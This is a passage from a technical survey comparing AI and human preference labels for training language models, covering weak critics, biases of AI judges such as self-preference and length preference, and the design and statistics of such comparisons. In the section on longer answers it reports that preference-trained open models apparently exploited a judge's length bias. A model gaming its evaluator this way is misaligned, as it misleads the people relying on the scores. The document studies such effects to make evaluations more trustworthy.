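The experiment did not include a student fine-tuned on PaLM 2 Large's own summaries. Such a student might also have matched the 71% win rate, since in Sharma and colleagues' experiments a student that imitated the critic's answers did at least as well as one that learned from the critic's labels.

This gap affects the claim about gains over the baseline more than the claim that the two kinds of label are equal. Win rates of 71% for the student trained on AI labels and 73% for the one trained on human labels put them 0.90 and 0.99 points above the baseline on the Bradley-Terry scale. If a student imitating PaLM 2 Large also came out 0.90 points above the baseline, the AI labels would have added nothing beyond imitation, and a developer would have little reason to collect them. But the student trained on human labels would still be only 0.09 points ahead of the one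 trained on AI labels, because that comparison doesn't involve the baseline's score.

Both students started training from the baseline, so the result shows only that the two kinds of label are about equal for a student that hasn't yet learned from PaLM 2 Large's answers. If they had started from a student that had already imitated PaLM 2 Large, the AI labels might have added little, as GPT-4's labels did for students that GPT-4 had taught. The human labels might still have taught the student human preferences that PaLM 2 Large's labels miss, and would then have done better.

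The helpful-dialogue comparison also used a baseline with no supervised training on the task, so some of the gain from either kind of label may come from adapting to this type of conversation. Comparing against a student fine-tuned on the replies that annotators chose would show how much.

### Critics no stronger than the student

PaLM 2 Large was much larger than the student, so Lee and colleagues also tried PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the critic for summaries. On pairs where annotators were confident, it agreed with them only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large and 73.8% for a model of intermediate size. Guessing would give 50%. When the two summaries in a pair were swapped, PaLM 2 Extra-Small still chose the same position for 56% of pairs.

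Raters still preferred the resulting student to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% with the large critic. The p-value for the difference is 0.07, so the large critic may have been slightly better, but most of the gain didn't depend on it.

A reward model can be more accurate than the labels it learns from. When Lee and colleagues trained one on the small critic's labels, it agreed with annotators on 66.4% of held-out pairs, a higher rate than the critic's own on the confident pairs. If some of the critic's errors follow no pattern, they partly cancel out over tens of thousands of pairs, while its correct judgments reinforce one another.

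The teachers were Reddit users writing short summaries of their own posts, and the small critic model may still have judged summaries better than those users wrote them.

The helpful-dialogue experiment went further and used the same model as student and critic. Instead of training a reward model, Lee and colleagues had the critic score each of the student's replies directly during reinforcement learning. The critic gave a probability to every score from 1 to 10, and the reward was based on the average weighted by those probabilities. If the critic gave 7 and 8 a probability of 50% each, the average would be 7.5. Raters preferred the trained student to the baseline 66% of the time, close to the 63% and 64% from the earlier comparison.

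No stronger model took part in this training, so the gain can't come from one. It may come from the student's ability to recognise a better reply than it usually writes. It may also come from the critic's instructions, which described a good reply as helpful and honest. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Testing a baseline with the same instructions in its own prompt would help, as would testing one that wrote several replies and returned the one it scored highest.

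Direct scoring also worked well for summaries. With the small critic, it won 74% of comparisons with the baseline, against 68% when the same critic's labels were used to train a reward model. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model loses some of the critic's information and becomes less reliable as the student's answers become less like those it was trained on. So how the critic's judgments reached the student mattered at least as much as the critic's size.

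### A critic with 125 million parameters

*Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024) tested a much weaker critic, OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters. The students had between 1.3 billion and 13 billion. The "teacher" in the title only labels pairs, so it is a critic in the sense used here.

They split Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data into two parts and trained the critic on the human labels in one part. The critic then labelled the pairs in the other part. It scored each answer by how much more probable its own preference training had made that answer, the same quantity the DPO loss uses. One student trained on these labels and another on the original human labels for the same pairs. Each student first learned to imitate the answers its labeller had chosen, then trained with DPO.

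Tao and Li compared the students using a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model that other developers had trained on preference data. Higher scores are better, and the scale has no natural unit. The table gives the average score for two students, each trained on human labels or on labels from one of three small critics.

| Source of the labels | Score of the OPT-1.3B student | Score of the Mistral 7B student |
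|---|---|---|
| People | 4.63 | 7.19 |
| OPT-125M | 4.84 | 7.90 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 4.55 | 7.27 |
| Pythia-160M | 4.87 | 8.01 |

Tao and Li conclude that a weak critic's labels can match or exceed human ones. For the smaller student, the evidence supports only a match. When they repeated the OPT-125M experiment on five other random splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 for the critic's labels and 4.67 for human labels, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. The difference of 0.14 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.23. GPT-4 also judged the answers of five students on 100 prompts, and the students trained on the weak critic's labels won about half the time.

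The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the critic learned to judge helpfulness from human labels. The experiment mostly shows that a small model can extend human judgments from some pairs to others. This can still save money, since Tao and Li report that the weak critic's labels came close to human ones even when people had labelled only one sixteenth of the data, or about 6,250 of 100,000 pairs.

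Training on human labels also helps explain why OPT-125M did as well as GPT-4 when Tao and Li used each as a critic. OPT-125M had learned from annotators' choices on the same kind of conversation, while GPT-4 had only a prompt describing the task. So a stronger model isn't necessarily a better critic for a particular dataset.

### Errors that do little harm

The OPT-125M critic agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. To test whether only the agreement rate mattered, Tao and Li reversed a random 39.4% of the human labels, which gave the same rate. The student trained on these labels scored 3.91, compared with 4.84 for the one trained on the critic's labels, so the critic's errors were less harmful than random ones.

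Under the Bradley-Terry model, random label errors shrink the reward gap between two answers. If people would prefer one answer to another 90% of the time, the gap is 2.2. Reversing 39.4% of the labels at random lowers the recorded preference to 58.5% and the gap to 0.34. The better answer still gets the higher reward, but the training signal for the student is much weaker.

The critic's errors were mostly on pairs of answers that were similar in quality. When the critic agreed with people, the evaluating reward model scored the chosen answer 2.27 points above the rejected one on average. When the critic disagreed, the answer people chose scored only 0.36 points higher. Mistakes on such close pairs do little harm, because the student learns to write an answer of about the same quality either way.

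The reward model agreed with the critic in 44.3% of the disagreements. Tao and Li take this as a sign that the critic was right and the annotators were wrong in nearly half of these cases. The two answers may also have been so close in quality that any judge's choice was nearly random. GPT-4's choices fit this explanation. When Tao and Li asked it to compare the same two answers ten times, it made its most common choice 84% of the time on pairs where the critic and the annotators agreed, but only 66% of the time where they disagreed.

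A critic that is wrong about clear differences would do much more damage. When Tao and Li trained a student only on pairs with reversed human labels, it scored 1.53, below the model's 2.22 before any fine-tuning. A critic's overall rate of agreement with people is therefore a poor guide to how useful its labels will be without information about which pairs it gets wrong.

### Correcting AI labels with human ones

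AI labels can be biased even when average results are equal. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) list known problems with AI judges, including a preference for longer answers and for models similar to themselves. They propose keeping the cheap AI labels but estimating their bias from a smaller set of pairs that people have labelled.

The critic labels the human-labelled pairs too, so each of those pairs has both kinds of label. With $\ell$ as the DPO loss on one pair, $L_{\text{AI}}$ as the average loss over the large AI-labelled set and $n$ as the number of human-labelled pairs, the corrected loss is

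$$L_{\text{AI}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big[\ell_i(\text{AI label}) - \ell_i(\text{human label})\big]$$

Pairs on which the critic and the human agree contribute nothing. For the other pairs, the bracket simplifies to $s_\theta(y_{\text{human}}) - s_\theta(y_{\text{AI}})$, where $y_{\text{human}}$ and $y_{\text{AI}}$ are the answers that the human and the critic chose. The formula subtracts this term, so the loss falls as the student moves towards the human's choice.

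If one model wrote the human-labelled answers and another wrote the AI-labelled ones, a difference in the labels could reflect a difference in the answers. The weight $w_i$ adjusts for this. It is the probability that the second model would have written the pair, divided by the probability that the first would have, so pairs more typical of the AI-labelled set count for more. If one model wrote both sets, every weight is 1.

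Xia and colleagues report that students trained in this way came close to a student trained entirely on human labels in tests on sentiment, summarisation and single-turn dialogue. They also did better than students trained on a simple mixture of human and AI labels. If the AI labels had been as good as the human ones in these tests, there would have been little to correct, so the equality found in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* probably doesn't hold for every critic and task.

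Simply mixing human and AI labels didn't help in Lee and colleagues' experiments either. When they trained a reward model for summaries on both human labels and labels from PaLM 2 Large, the student won 71% of comparisons with the baseline, versus 74% with human labels alone. The difference wasn't significant, but adding AI labels gave no large benefit.

### Why human preferences beat human demonstrations

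Several studies have found that training on human preferences improves a student that has already learned from human-written answers, even if imitating a strong model's answers works as well as learning from its preferences. Sharma and colleagues suggest that annotators who have to write thousands of detailed answers may lack the knowledge or incentive to do it well, but may still recognise and prefer a detailed answer when they see one. Human preferences can then reflect a higher standard than human demonstrations do, whereas a strong language model can easily write detailed answers.

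Sharma and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but if people choose better than they write, raters should prefer the trained student's answers to human-written ones. That happened in Lee and colleagues' summarisation experiment, where raters preferred summaries from the student trained on human labels to the Reddit users' own 80% of the time, and summaries from the student trained on AI labels 79% of the time.

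These figures support only part of the explanation. They show that the human demonstrations were weak, but the AI labels did as well as the human ones, so the advantage doesn't depend on any special quality of human preferences. The Reddit users also wrote their summaries for other forum users, often casually, and paid annotators working carefully might have done better.

A rough calculation suggests that the baseline student, trained only by imitation, already wrote better summaries than the people it copied. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the student trained on AI labels was 1.32 points above the Reddit summaries and 0.90 above the baseline. This puts the baseline 0.43 points above the Reddit summaries, a win rate of about 61%. The figures for human labels give about 60%. These win rates are estimates, not measured results, and they assume that raters' choices fit a single scale. They are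 plausible because a student that learns from many thousands of summaries may pick up what is typical of them without copying individual writers' mistakes.

A simpler explanation is that the demonstrator's strength matters more than whether it is a person or a machine. GPT-4 wrote much better answers than the students that Sharma and colleagues trained, so copying it helped them a lot. The Reddit users apparently wrote worse summaries than PaLM 2 Extra-Small could, so that student had little to learn from them and more to gain from a judge that could pick its best attempts. If this explanation is right, careful expert demonstrations could help a weak student more than human preferences do, just as GPT-4's did. Sharma and colleagues' explanation would then be one reason human demonstrators are often weak. To test the two explanations, researchers could pay the same experts for the same number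 of hours either to write answers or to rank them, and train a student on each kind of data.

### When there is no stronger model to learn from

Imitation beat preference training in Sharma and colleagues' experiments because GPT-4 was available to copy. A developer whose model is already as strong as any available teacher doesn't have that option. A model learns little from copying its own answers, and human demonstrations help only if the writers are better than the model at the task. Preference training is therefore more attractive to such a developer than those experiments suggest.

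The best evidence that AI feedback can help without a stronger teacher is the helpful-dialogue result, in which a model improved by learning from its own scores. The small summarisation critic and OPT-125M also support this, since neither was stronger than the student it helped to train. OPT-125M is especially relevant because frontier developers will often have to rely on critics weaker than the model they are training. It also suggests a cheap way to get such a critic, by training a small model on several thousand human labels and using it to label the rest of the data.

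Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, labelling a pair of summaries would cost about $0.06 with GPT-4 and $0.67 with human annotators. Labelling all 92,000 pairs in the OpenAI dataset would cost about $5,500 with the model and $62,000 with people. These figures exclude the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI labelling.

This evidence is limited to small student models and to short summaries and conversations, which a person can judge quickly. Lee and colleagues also tested only one round of training, so their results don't show how far a model can improve by learning repeatedly from its own judgments. The gains will probably shrink once the student stops producing answers better than its usual ones.

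A model that judges its own answers may also miss its own mistakes. If it is confidently wrong about a fact, it will tend to write the error and then reward it. These are errors about clear differences, the kind that did the most harm in Tao and Li's experiments, and more labels from the same model won't remove them. A developer without a stronger teacher therefore has a good reason to use its human labels on a random sample of the pairs the model has already labelled, because disagreements can reveal what the model gets wrong. For fields such as medicine and law, Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard.

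## Strong models as judges of the final result

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, people rated the trained students. Sharma and colleagues instead used a strong model as the rater, and the same model had written example answers for some students and labelled training pairs for others. If the judge favours students trained with one method, two methods can look equal when one is better.

### How AlpacaEval produces a score

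Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) write in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the AlpacaEval benchmark came out of the development of Alpaca, an early open model that follows instructions. The benchmark's 805 prompts represent the requests that people typed into Alpaca's online demo. The student and a reference model answer every prompt. A judge model then reads each prompt with the two answers, in random order, and picks one. The student's win rate is the judge's average probability of picking its answer, so a model compared with itself scores 50%. Sharma and colleagues used the original version of the benchmark. Version 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both reference and judge.

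The Sharma study gives its judge short instructions to pick the answer that best matches the prompt, without explaining the choice, which can be "subjective". A worked example contrasts a proper description of an eye doctor's job with a joke about poking people's eyes. The judge has no correct answers to compare with, and its instructions don't include checking facts.

### Two biases that pull in opposite directions

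On the Bradley-Terry scale, we can split the score that a judge gives a student into three parts, $q + t + f$. Here $q$ is the quality that careful independent readers would find, $t$ is extra credit for matching the judge's particular taste, and $f$ is extra credit for text that resembles the judge's own. The reference model's score cancels when two students face the same reference. The measured gap between an imitator $I$ and a preference-trained student $P$ is therefore

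$$(q_I - q_P) + (t_I - t_P) + (f_I - f_P)$$

Equal win rates show that this sum is close to zero, which is different from showing that the two students are equally good.

Training on GPT-4's labels should raise $t$, which is why Sharma and colleagues expected their shared critic and evaluator to favour preference training.

Training on GPT-4's answers should raise $f$. The student with GPT-3.5 as teacher and GPT-4 as critic never trained on GPT-4's text, so its $f$ would rise less than that of the student that imitated GPT-4. The two biases may also overlap, because if GPT-4's labels favour text like its own, they will push a preference-trained student towards such text too.

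### Judges and their own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets. Each model then compared its own summaries with those by the other models and by human writers, judging every pair in both orders.

All three models favoured their own summaries. This can be shown without knowing which summaries were better. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 70% chance of beating Llama 2's. If Llama 2 judged by the same standards, it would give its own summaries 30%. If it gave them 45% instead, the two figures would add up to 115%, and at least one judge would be favouring its own summaries. The sums for the real pairs of models exceeded 100%. This doesn't show how large each model's bias was, and Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't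 control for quality with human ratings.

They also found that GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When they trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries rose along with their ability to recognise them. On one dataset, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary was labelled with their name, even after the researchers swapped the labels. The swap had no clear effect on the other dataset or on Llama 2.

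A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better or because it is biased towards them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) criticises simple measures of self-preference for mixing these two causes, and compares a model's scores with reference judgments instead. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show that the simple measure can mislead. They collected 9,312 judgments from models in four open families, with no model judging its own answers. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 points more than other families' answers, while the Yi judge showed no gap. But Qwen's answers were the best of the four families' and Yi's were the worst.

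Awuni and colleagues then kept the answers fixed and compared the judges. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, against 54.4% from the other three judges, a lift of 7.6 points. The lift was also 7.6 points for Yi (49.7% against 42.1%), 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Adding human quality judgments to the analysis didn't shrink the effect. The average lift, 6.7 points, was larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent entries in a top-ten list from AlpacaEval 2.0.

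Familiarity may be part of the explanation. Judges gave text from their own family about twice the probability per token that they gave other text, and accounting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity causes the preference. If it does, the finding applies directly to imitation, since a student that copies GPT-4's answers learns to write text to which GPT-4 assigns high probability.

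Other studies found a less uniform pattern. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet after controlling for quality, almost none in weaker Claude models, and a bias against its own outputs in Llama 3 8B. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge marked its own family down by 2.8. The bias is common, but we can't infer its size or direction from the judge's name.

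*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared judges of medical answers and found that each ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Concealing which model wrote an answer removed only about 8% of this bias.

The order of the answers also affects judges' choices. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of comparisons and Llama 2 in 89%. AlpacaEval randomizes the order so that position favours neither side, but choices based on position still pull win rates towards 50%. If a quarter of a judge's choices depended only on position, a true win rate of 70% would appear as 65%, and the gaps between students' win rates would shrink by a quarter. The gaps would shrink less if the reversals occurred mainly between answers of similar quality.

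### Students that learned from the judge

A student trained on GPT-4's answers is a different model from GPT-4, so GPT-4's self-preference might not extend to it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned copies of two base models on each set of answers. For each pair of teachers, they compared the two resulting students, using each teacher in turn as the judge.

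Their leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average under the two judges, as a percentage of that average. For evenly matched students, a score of 18% means that a student wins 59% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 41% when its rival's teacher does. Besides AlpacaEval 2.0, they used Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts.

| The two teachers, also the judges | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen 14B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 14B, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
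|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but every large score involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may have no bias towards their own students, or they may share a preference that Gemini lacks, in which case each would favour the other's student as much as its own. The scores can't show which is true, because they only compare one judge with another.

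*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) makes shared taste more plausible. It found an average correlation of 0.84 between how similar a model's behavior was to the judge's and the score the judge gave it, and the correlation remained after controlling for accuracy.

Li and colleagues also found that leakage grew with the share of the teacher's text in the training data. In the Sharma experiments, students that imitated GPT-4 trained only on its text after pre-training.

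### Longer answers

Judges often prefer longer answers. Dubois and colleagues showed this by telling the same models to be concise or detailed. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed.

Their correction fits a regression to the judge's choices. If $p$ is the probability that the judge prefers model $m$'s answer to baseline $b$'s on prompt $x$, then

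$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x$$

The lengths of the answers are $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them. The $\theta$ terms capture the models' general strength, $\gamma_x$ captures the difficulty of the prompt, and $\phi$ captures the judge's response to length. Because $\tanh$ flattens out, making a large length difference even larger has little effect. Setting the length term to zero gives the predicted win rate for answers of equal length. For example, if $\phi$ is 0.5 and a model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, a raw win rate of 60% becomes about 51% after this correction.

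After the correction, the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the correlation between the model ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

The biggest falls in rank were among open models that had preference training. One Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were much shorter, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. Dubois and colleagues say this fits the hypothesis that open models had exploited the judge's length bias.

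Sharma and colleagues did not correct their reported win rates for answer length. If preference training lengthened their students' answers, a correction would lower those students' scores and strengthen the case for imitation. But an imitator also picks up the length of its teacher's answers, so the net effect is uncertain. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) also points out that the correction uses a regression that needs both long and short answers from each model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them.

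People have the same bias. Lee and colleagues found that summaries averaged 164 characters from the student trained on AI labels and 161 from the one trained on human labels, against 132 for the baseline. They fitted a similar regression to the raters' choices and used it to predict the win rates at equal length.

| Comparison | Summaries, raw | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue, raw | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
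|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against the baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against the baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

For summaries, correcting for length removed more than half of each student's lead on the Bradley-Terry scale. It hardly affected the comparison between AI and human labels, since both made the summaries longer by about the same amount. On another dataset of human preferences, neither kind of label gave a meaningful improvement over the baseline after Lee and colleagues corrected for length. The correction may also remove real differences in quality, because a longer summary can cover more of the post.

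### Style without ability

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found that imitation can raise judges' ratings of a student model without improving its ability. They trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, much of it from ShareGPT, the source of the Sharma prompts. Crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated the students' answers as equal or better about 70% of the time. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

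On tests with known answers, however, training on the broad mixture of conversations did not improve the models' performance on factual questions, academic problems or coding, and sometimes made it worse. On Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before training and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31.

The students had learned how ChatGPT writes. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the untrained model also used a list 13% of the time, the best-trained model 81%, and ChatGPT, sampled a second time, 83%. When asked to compare two learning algorithms, one student wrote an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, as ChatGPT did, but its claims were wrong.

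Imitation can still teach an ability when the training examples use it. Gudibande and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in Natural Questions, and its score rose from 20 to 27. The later Klear-Reasoner distillation experiments fit this, since the student that learned from the strongest teacher's worked solutions also solved the most contest problems. Sharma and colleagues' ShareGPT prompts are closer to the broad mixture, so much of what their students gained from GPT-4 may have been style.

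### What different judges can settle

Human raters can show whether people like a student's answers, which is the stated aim of preference training. They have no inherent preference for GPT-4's style, but they reward length and confident presentation, and crowd workers miss factual errors. Such raters' preference for one method is therefore weak evidence that its answers are more accurate.

A judge from an unrelated developer can show whether a result depends on one model's preferences. Dubois and colleagues compared the same five models with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges. Mistral Large won 45.5% of its comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo when it was the judge, but 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo judged and 28.2% when Claude did. Part of this gap reflects general leniency, since Mistral Large also gave the other models higher scores. All three judges ranked the models in the same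 order, but the gaps between most of the models were wide, and methods that differ by a few points could easily change places. An unrelated judge is also not fully independent if strong models have similar preferences.

Tests with checkable answers don't depend on a judge's taste. They can show whether a student solves more problems or knows more facts, but not whether its advice is clear or its tone suits the reader. A student may improve on these tests but not on tests scored by a judge, or the reverse, so researchers who claim that two methods are equal need to state which kind they used.

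### How much the imitation result depends on the judge

The finding that imitating GPT-4 beat training on GPT-4's labels with GPT-3.5 as the teacher is the most vulnerable to judge bias, because only the imitator trained on the judge's own text. A rough check is possible with Mistral 7B, where the preference-trained student had a win rate of 71.1% and the imitator an estimated 77% or 80%.

Awuni and colleagues' average family lift equals about 0.27 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. Subtracting it from the imitator's score would reduce the imitator's win rate to about 72% or 75%. Li and colleagues' AlpacaEval result for GPT-4o and Gemini implies a bias of about 0.37 points relative to a judge midway between the two, and subtracting that instead would reduce the win rate to about 70% or 73%. Correcting for their result for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 would barely change the win rate.

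These corrections come from other models and tasks, and they leave out the advantage the preference-trained student gets from learning what the judge favors. They suggest that the imitator's lead could be due to the choice of judge, while a finding that the two methods are roughly equal would probably hold with a different judge.

The other main finding, that preference training adds little once a student has trained on GPT-4's text, depends less on the judge. Both students in that comparison had trained on GPT-4's text, so any credit they got for resembling GPT-4 should be similar. The remaining bias favours the student trained on GPT-4's labels, because GPT-4 as a judge rewards the same things those labels could teach. A large benefit from preference training should therefore have shown up in the score.

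Neither finding shows whether the students became more accurate. *Olmo 3* and Geng and colleagues measured DPO's gains on benchmarks of mathematics and other skills, but Sharma and colleagues measured only how often GPT-4 or Claude preferred their students' answers. Imitation may have matched AI feedback on that measure because both methods taught the student to write in a way the judge prefers.

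## How to design a comparison that controls for teacher strength

To find out what preference training adds, an experimenter has to vary the source of the example answers and the source of the labels separately, and keep everything else the same. Sharma and colleagues did this with AI models but used no human labels. Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels but never trained a student to imitate the model that produced the AI labels. Testing both the source of the example answers and the difference between human and AI labels takes more training runs than either study made, though few projects need all of them.

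### Nine training recipes

The example answers can come from people, a weak model or a strong model. Labels can come from people or the strong model, or the student can go without labels and only imitate the answers. Combining these options gives nine recipes to compare, called arms. The table shows invented win rates for the five arms in the worked example and dashes for the other four.

| Source of example answers | No labels | Human labels | Strong model's labels |
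|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | – |
| Weak model | 45% | 55% | 59% |
| Strong model | 63% | – | 64% |

Every arm should train on the same prompts. A student without preference labels imitates answers to all of them, while a student with labels imitates answers to some and learns from preferences on the rest. If the student without labels trained only on the prompts that both students imitate, the other student would have seen more prompts as well as labels, and its lead could come from either or both.

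Each question about the training data needs its own pair of arms. The last column gives the standard error of the difference, assuming 805 test prompts per arm.

| Question | Arms to compare | Invented difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do strong labels help a student with a weak teacher? | 59 and 45 | 14 points | 2.5 |
| Do strong labels help a student with a strong teacher? | 64 and 63 | 1 point | 2.4 |
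| Does a strong teacher beat a weak one, without labels? | 63 and 45 | 18 points | 2.4 |
| Do the strong model's labels beat human labels? | 59 and 55 | 4 points | 2.5 |
| Do the strong model's answers beat its labels? | 63 and 59 | 4 points | 2.4 |

The 14-point difference is the naive gain, the kind of figure that developers reported in 2023. The 1-point difference is the matched-teacher gain, because the model that supplies the labels also wrote the example answers for both students. Let $W(t,c)$ be the win rate with teacher $t$ and label source $c$. The gap between the two gains is

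$$\big[W(\text{weak},\text{strong}) - W(\text{weak},\text{none})\big] - \big[W(\text{strong},\text{strong}) - W(\text{strong},\text{none})\big] = 14 - 1 = 13$$

Statisticians call this quantity an interaction. Here, the labels add 13 fewer points when the student has already learned from the strong model's answers.

The weakest and strongest arms are 19 points apart. If labels are added first and the teacher is improved second, the labels account for 14 points and the teacher for 5. In the reverse order, the teacher accounts for 18 points and the labels for 1. Both orders are legitimate, so the drop from 14 points to 1 doesn't mean that teacher strength caused 13 of the 14 points. A paper should publish all four win rates instead of a single percentage attributed to one cause.

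The ceiling on win rates explains little of the interaction in this example. The naive gain is about 0.56 on the Bradley-Terry scale, which would lift a student's win rate from 63% to 75%. The ceiling alone would therefore shrink the gain from 14 points to 12, whereas the gain in the example shrinks to 1.

Two explanations remain. The strong model's labels may repeat what its answers have already taught, or the student may have become hard to improve by any method. Human labels on the strong teacher's student, one of the arms with a dash, would help distinguish them. If human labels raised that student from 63% to 68%, the student still had room to improve, and the strong model's labels were probably redundant. If human labels didn't help either, both explanations would remain possible.

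The top row matters for claims about human feedback. Comparing its first two cells shows whether human preferences improve on human demonstrations, and comparing its last two shows how the critics differ for a student that learned from people. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that human annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and that a designer has to decide whether to aim for average preferences or those of a particular group. The people who judge the students should come from the same population as the people who label, but be different individuals.

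### What 805 prompts can show

For a win rate $p$ on $n$ prompts, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or about 1.7 points for each arm in the example. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a difference between two independent scores as

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

This produces the standard errors of about 2.5 points in the table. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from −0.8 to 8.8 points for the 4-point gap between AI and human labels, and from −3.7 to 5.7 points for the matched-teacher gain. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The 13-point interaction has a larger standard error, about 3.4 points, because it combines four win rates, but it is still almost four standard errors from zero.

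Pairing makes better use of the same test. The two students answer identical prompts, and some prompts are easy for both or hard for both. Subtracting one student's score from the other's on each prompt removes this shared variation. Miller's formula becomes

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two students' scores across prompts. With $\rho = 0.5$, the value in one of Miller's illustrations, the standard error falls from 2.5 points to 1.7. The interval for the 4-point gap then runs from 0.6 to 7.4, which excludes zero. The 1-point gain is still indistinguishable from zero.

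An evaluator can also compare the two students' answers directly with each other instead of with a fixed rival's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a student that wins 59% of the time against a rival would win about 54% of the time against a student that wins 55% against the same rival. With a standard error of 1.8 points, that result is about as clear as the one from the paired analysis.

Sampling several answers per prompt from each student reduces the noise further. In an example where difficulty varies evenly across questions, Miller calculates that four answers per question halve the variance of a model's score, and that no number of answers can remove more than two thirds of it. The answers to each prompt should be averaged into one score, because counting them as separate prompts would make the result look more precise than it is. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that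 combining pairing with averaging lets a controlled experiment detect differences several times smaller.

Even with these methods, a test of this size can't reliably detect a 1-point gain. An 80% chance of detecting a true 1-point gain would take about 36,000 prompts with independent samples, or 18,000 with paired samples correlated at 0.5. It is more practical to decide beforehand what gain would be too small to matter, then check whether the data rule out any larger gain. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such limits, called equivalence bounds.

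Suppose the experimenter chooses a bound of 5 points. An equivalence test usually uses a 90% interval. With pairing, that interval for the matched-teacher gain runs from −1.8 to 3.8 points. This is within the 5-point bound, so the data support the claim that strong labels add less than 5 points. The interval extends past a 3-point bound, so the data couldn't support the stronger claim that the labels add almost nothing.

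### Repeating the training

The formulas above leave out the variation from training the same recipe again with a different random seed.

*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) trained each method three times. On the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, the standard deviations across runs ranged from 1.2 to 2.0 points for the largest student in one group of tasks.

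A student trained on AI labels can beat one trained on human labels because of its random seed. Suppose each arm in the invented example varies by 1.5 points from run to run. With one run per arm, the paired standard error of the 4-point gap rises from 1.7 to 2.7 points, and the gap is again indistinguishable from zero. Three runs per arm would reduce the standard error to 2.1, almost enough to distinguish the gap from zero, and five would reduce it to about 2.0, which is just enough.

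Training one recipe twice and comparing the two students as if they came from different recipes shows how large an accidental gap can be, since there is no true difference to find. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses a similar null test, with two samples from one model. It also cites a 2026 finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If the errors in this example were 60% too small, the interaction's standard error would grow from 3.4 to 8.6 points, and even a 13-point interaction would be uncertain. A conference checklist in *Beyond Pairs* (2026) includes an item for stating which source of variation the error bars capture, such as the test data or the random starting point of training.

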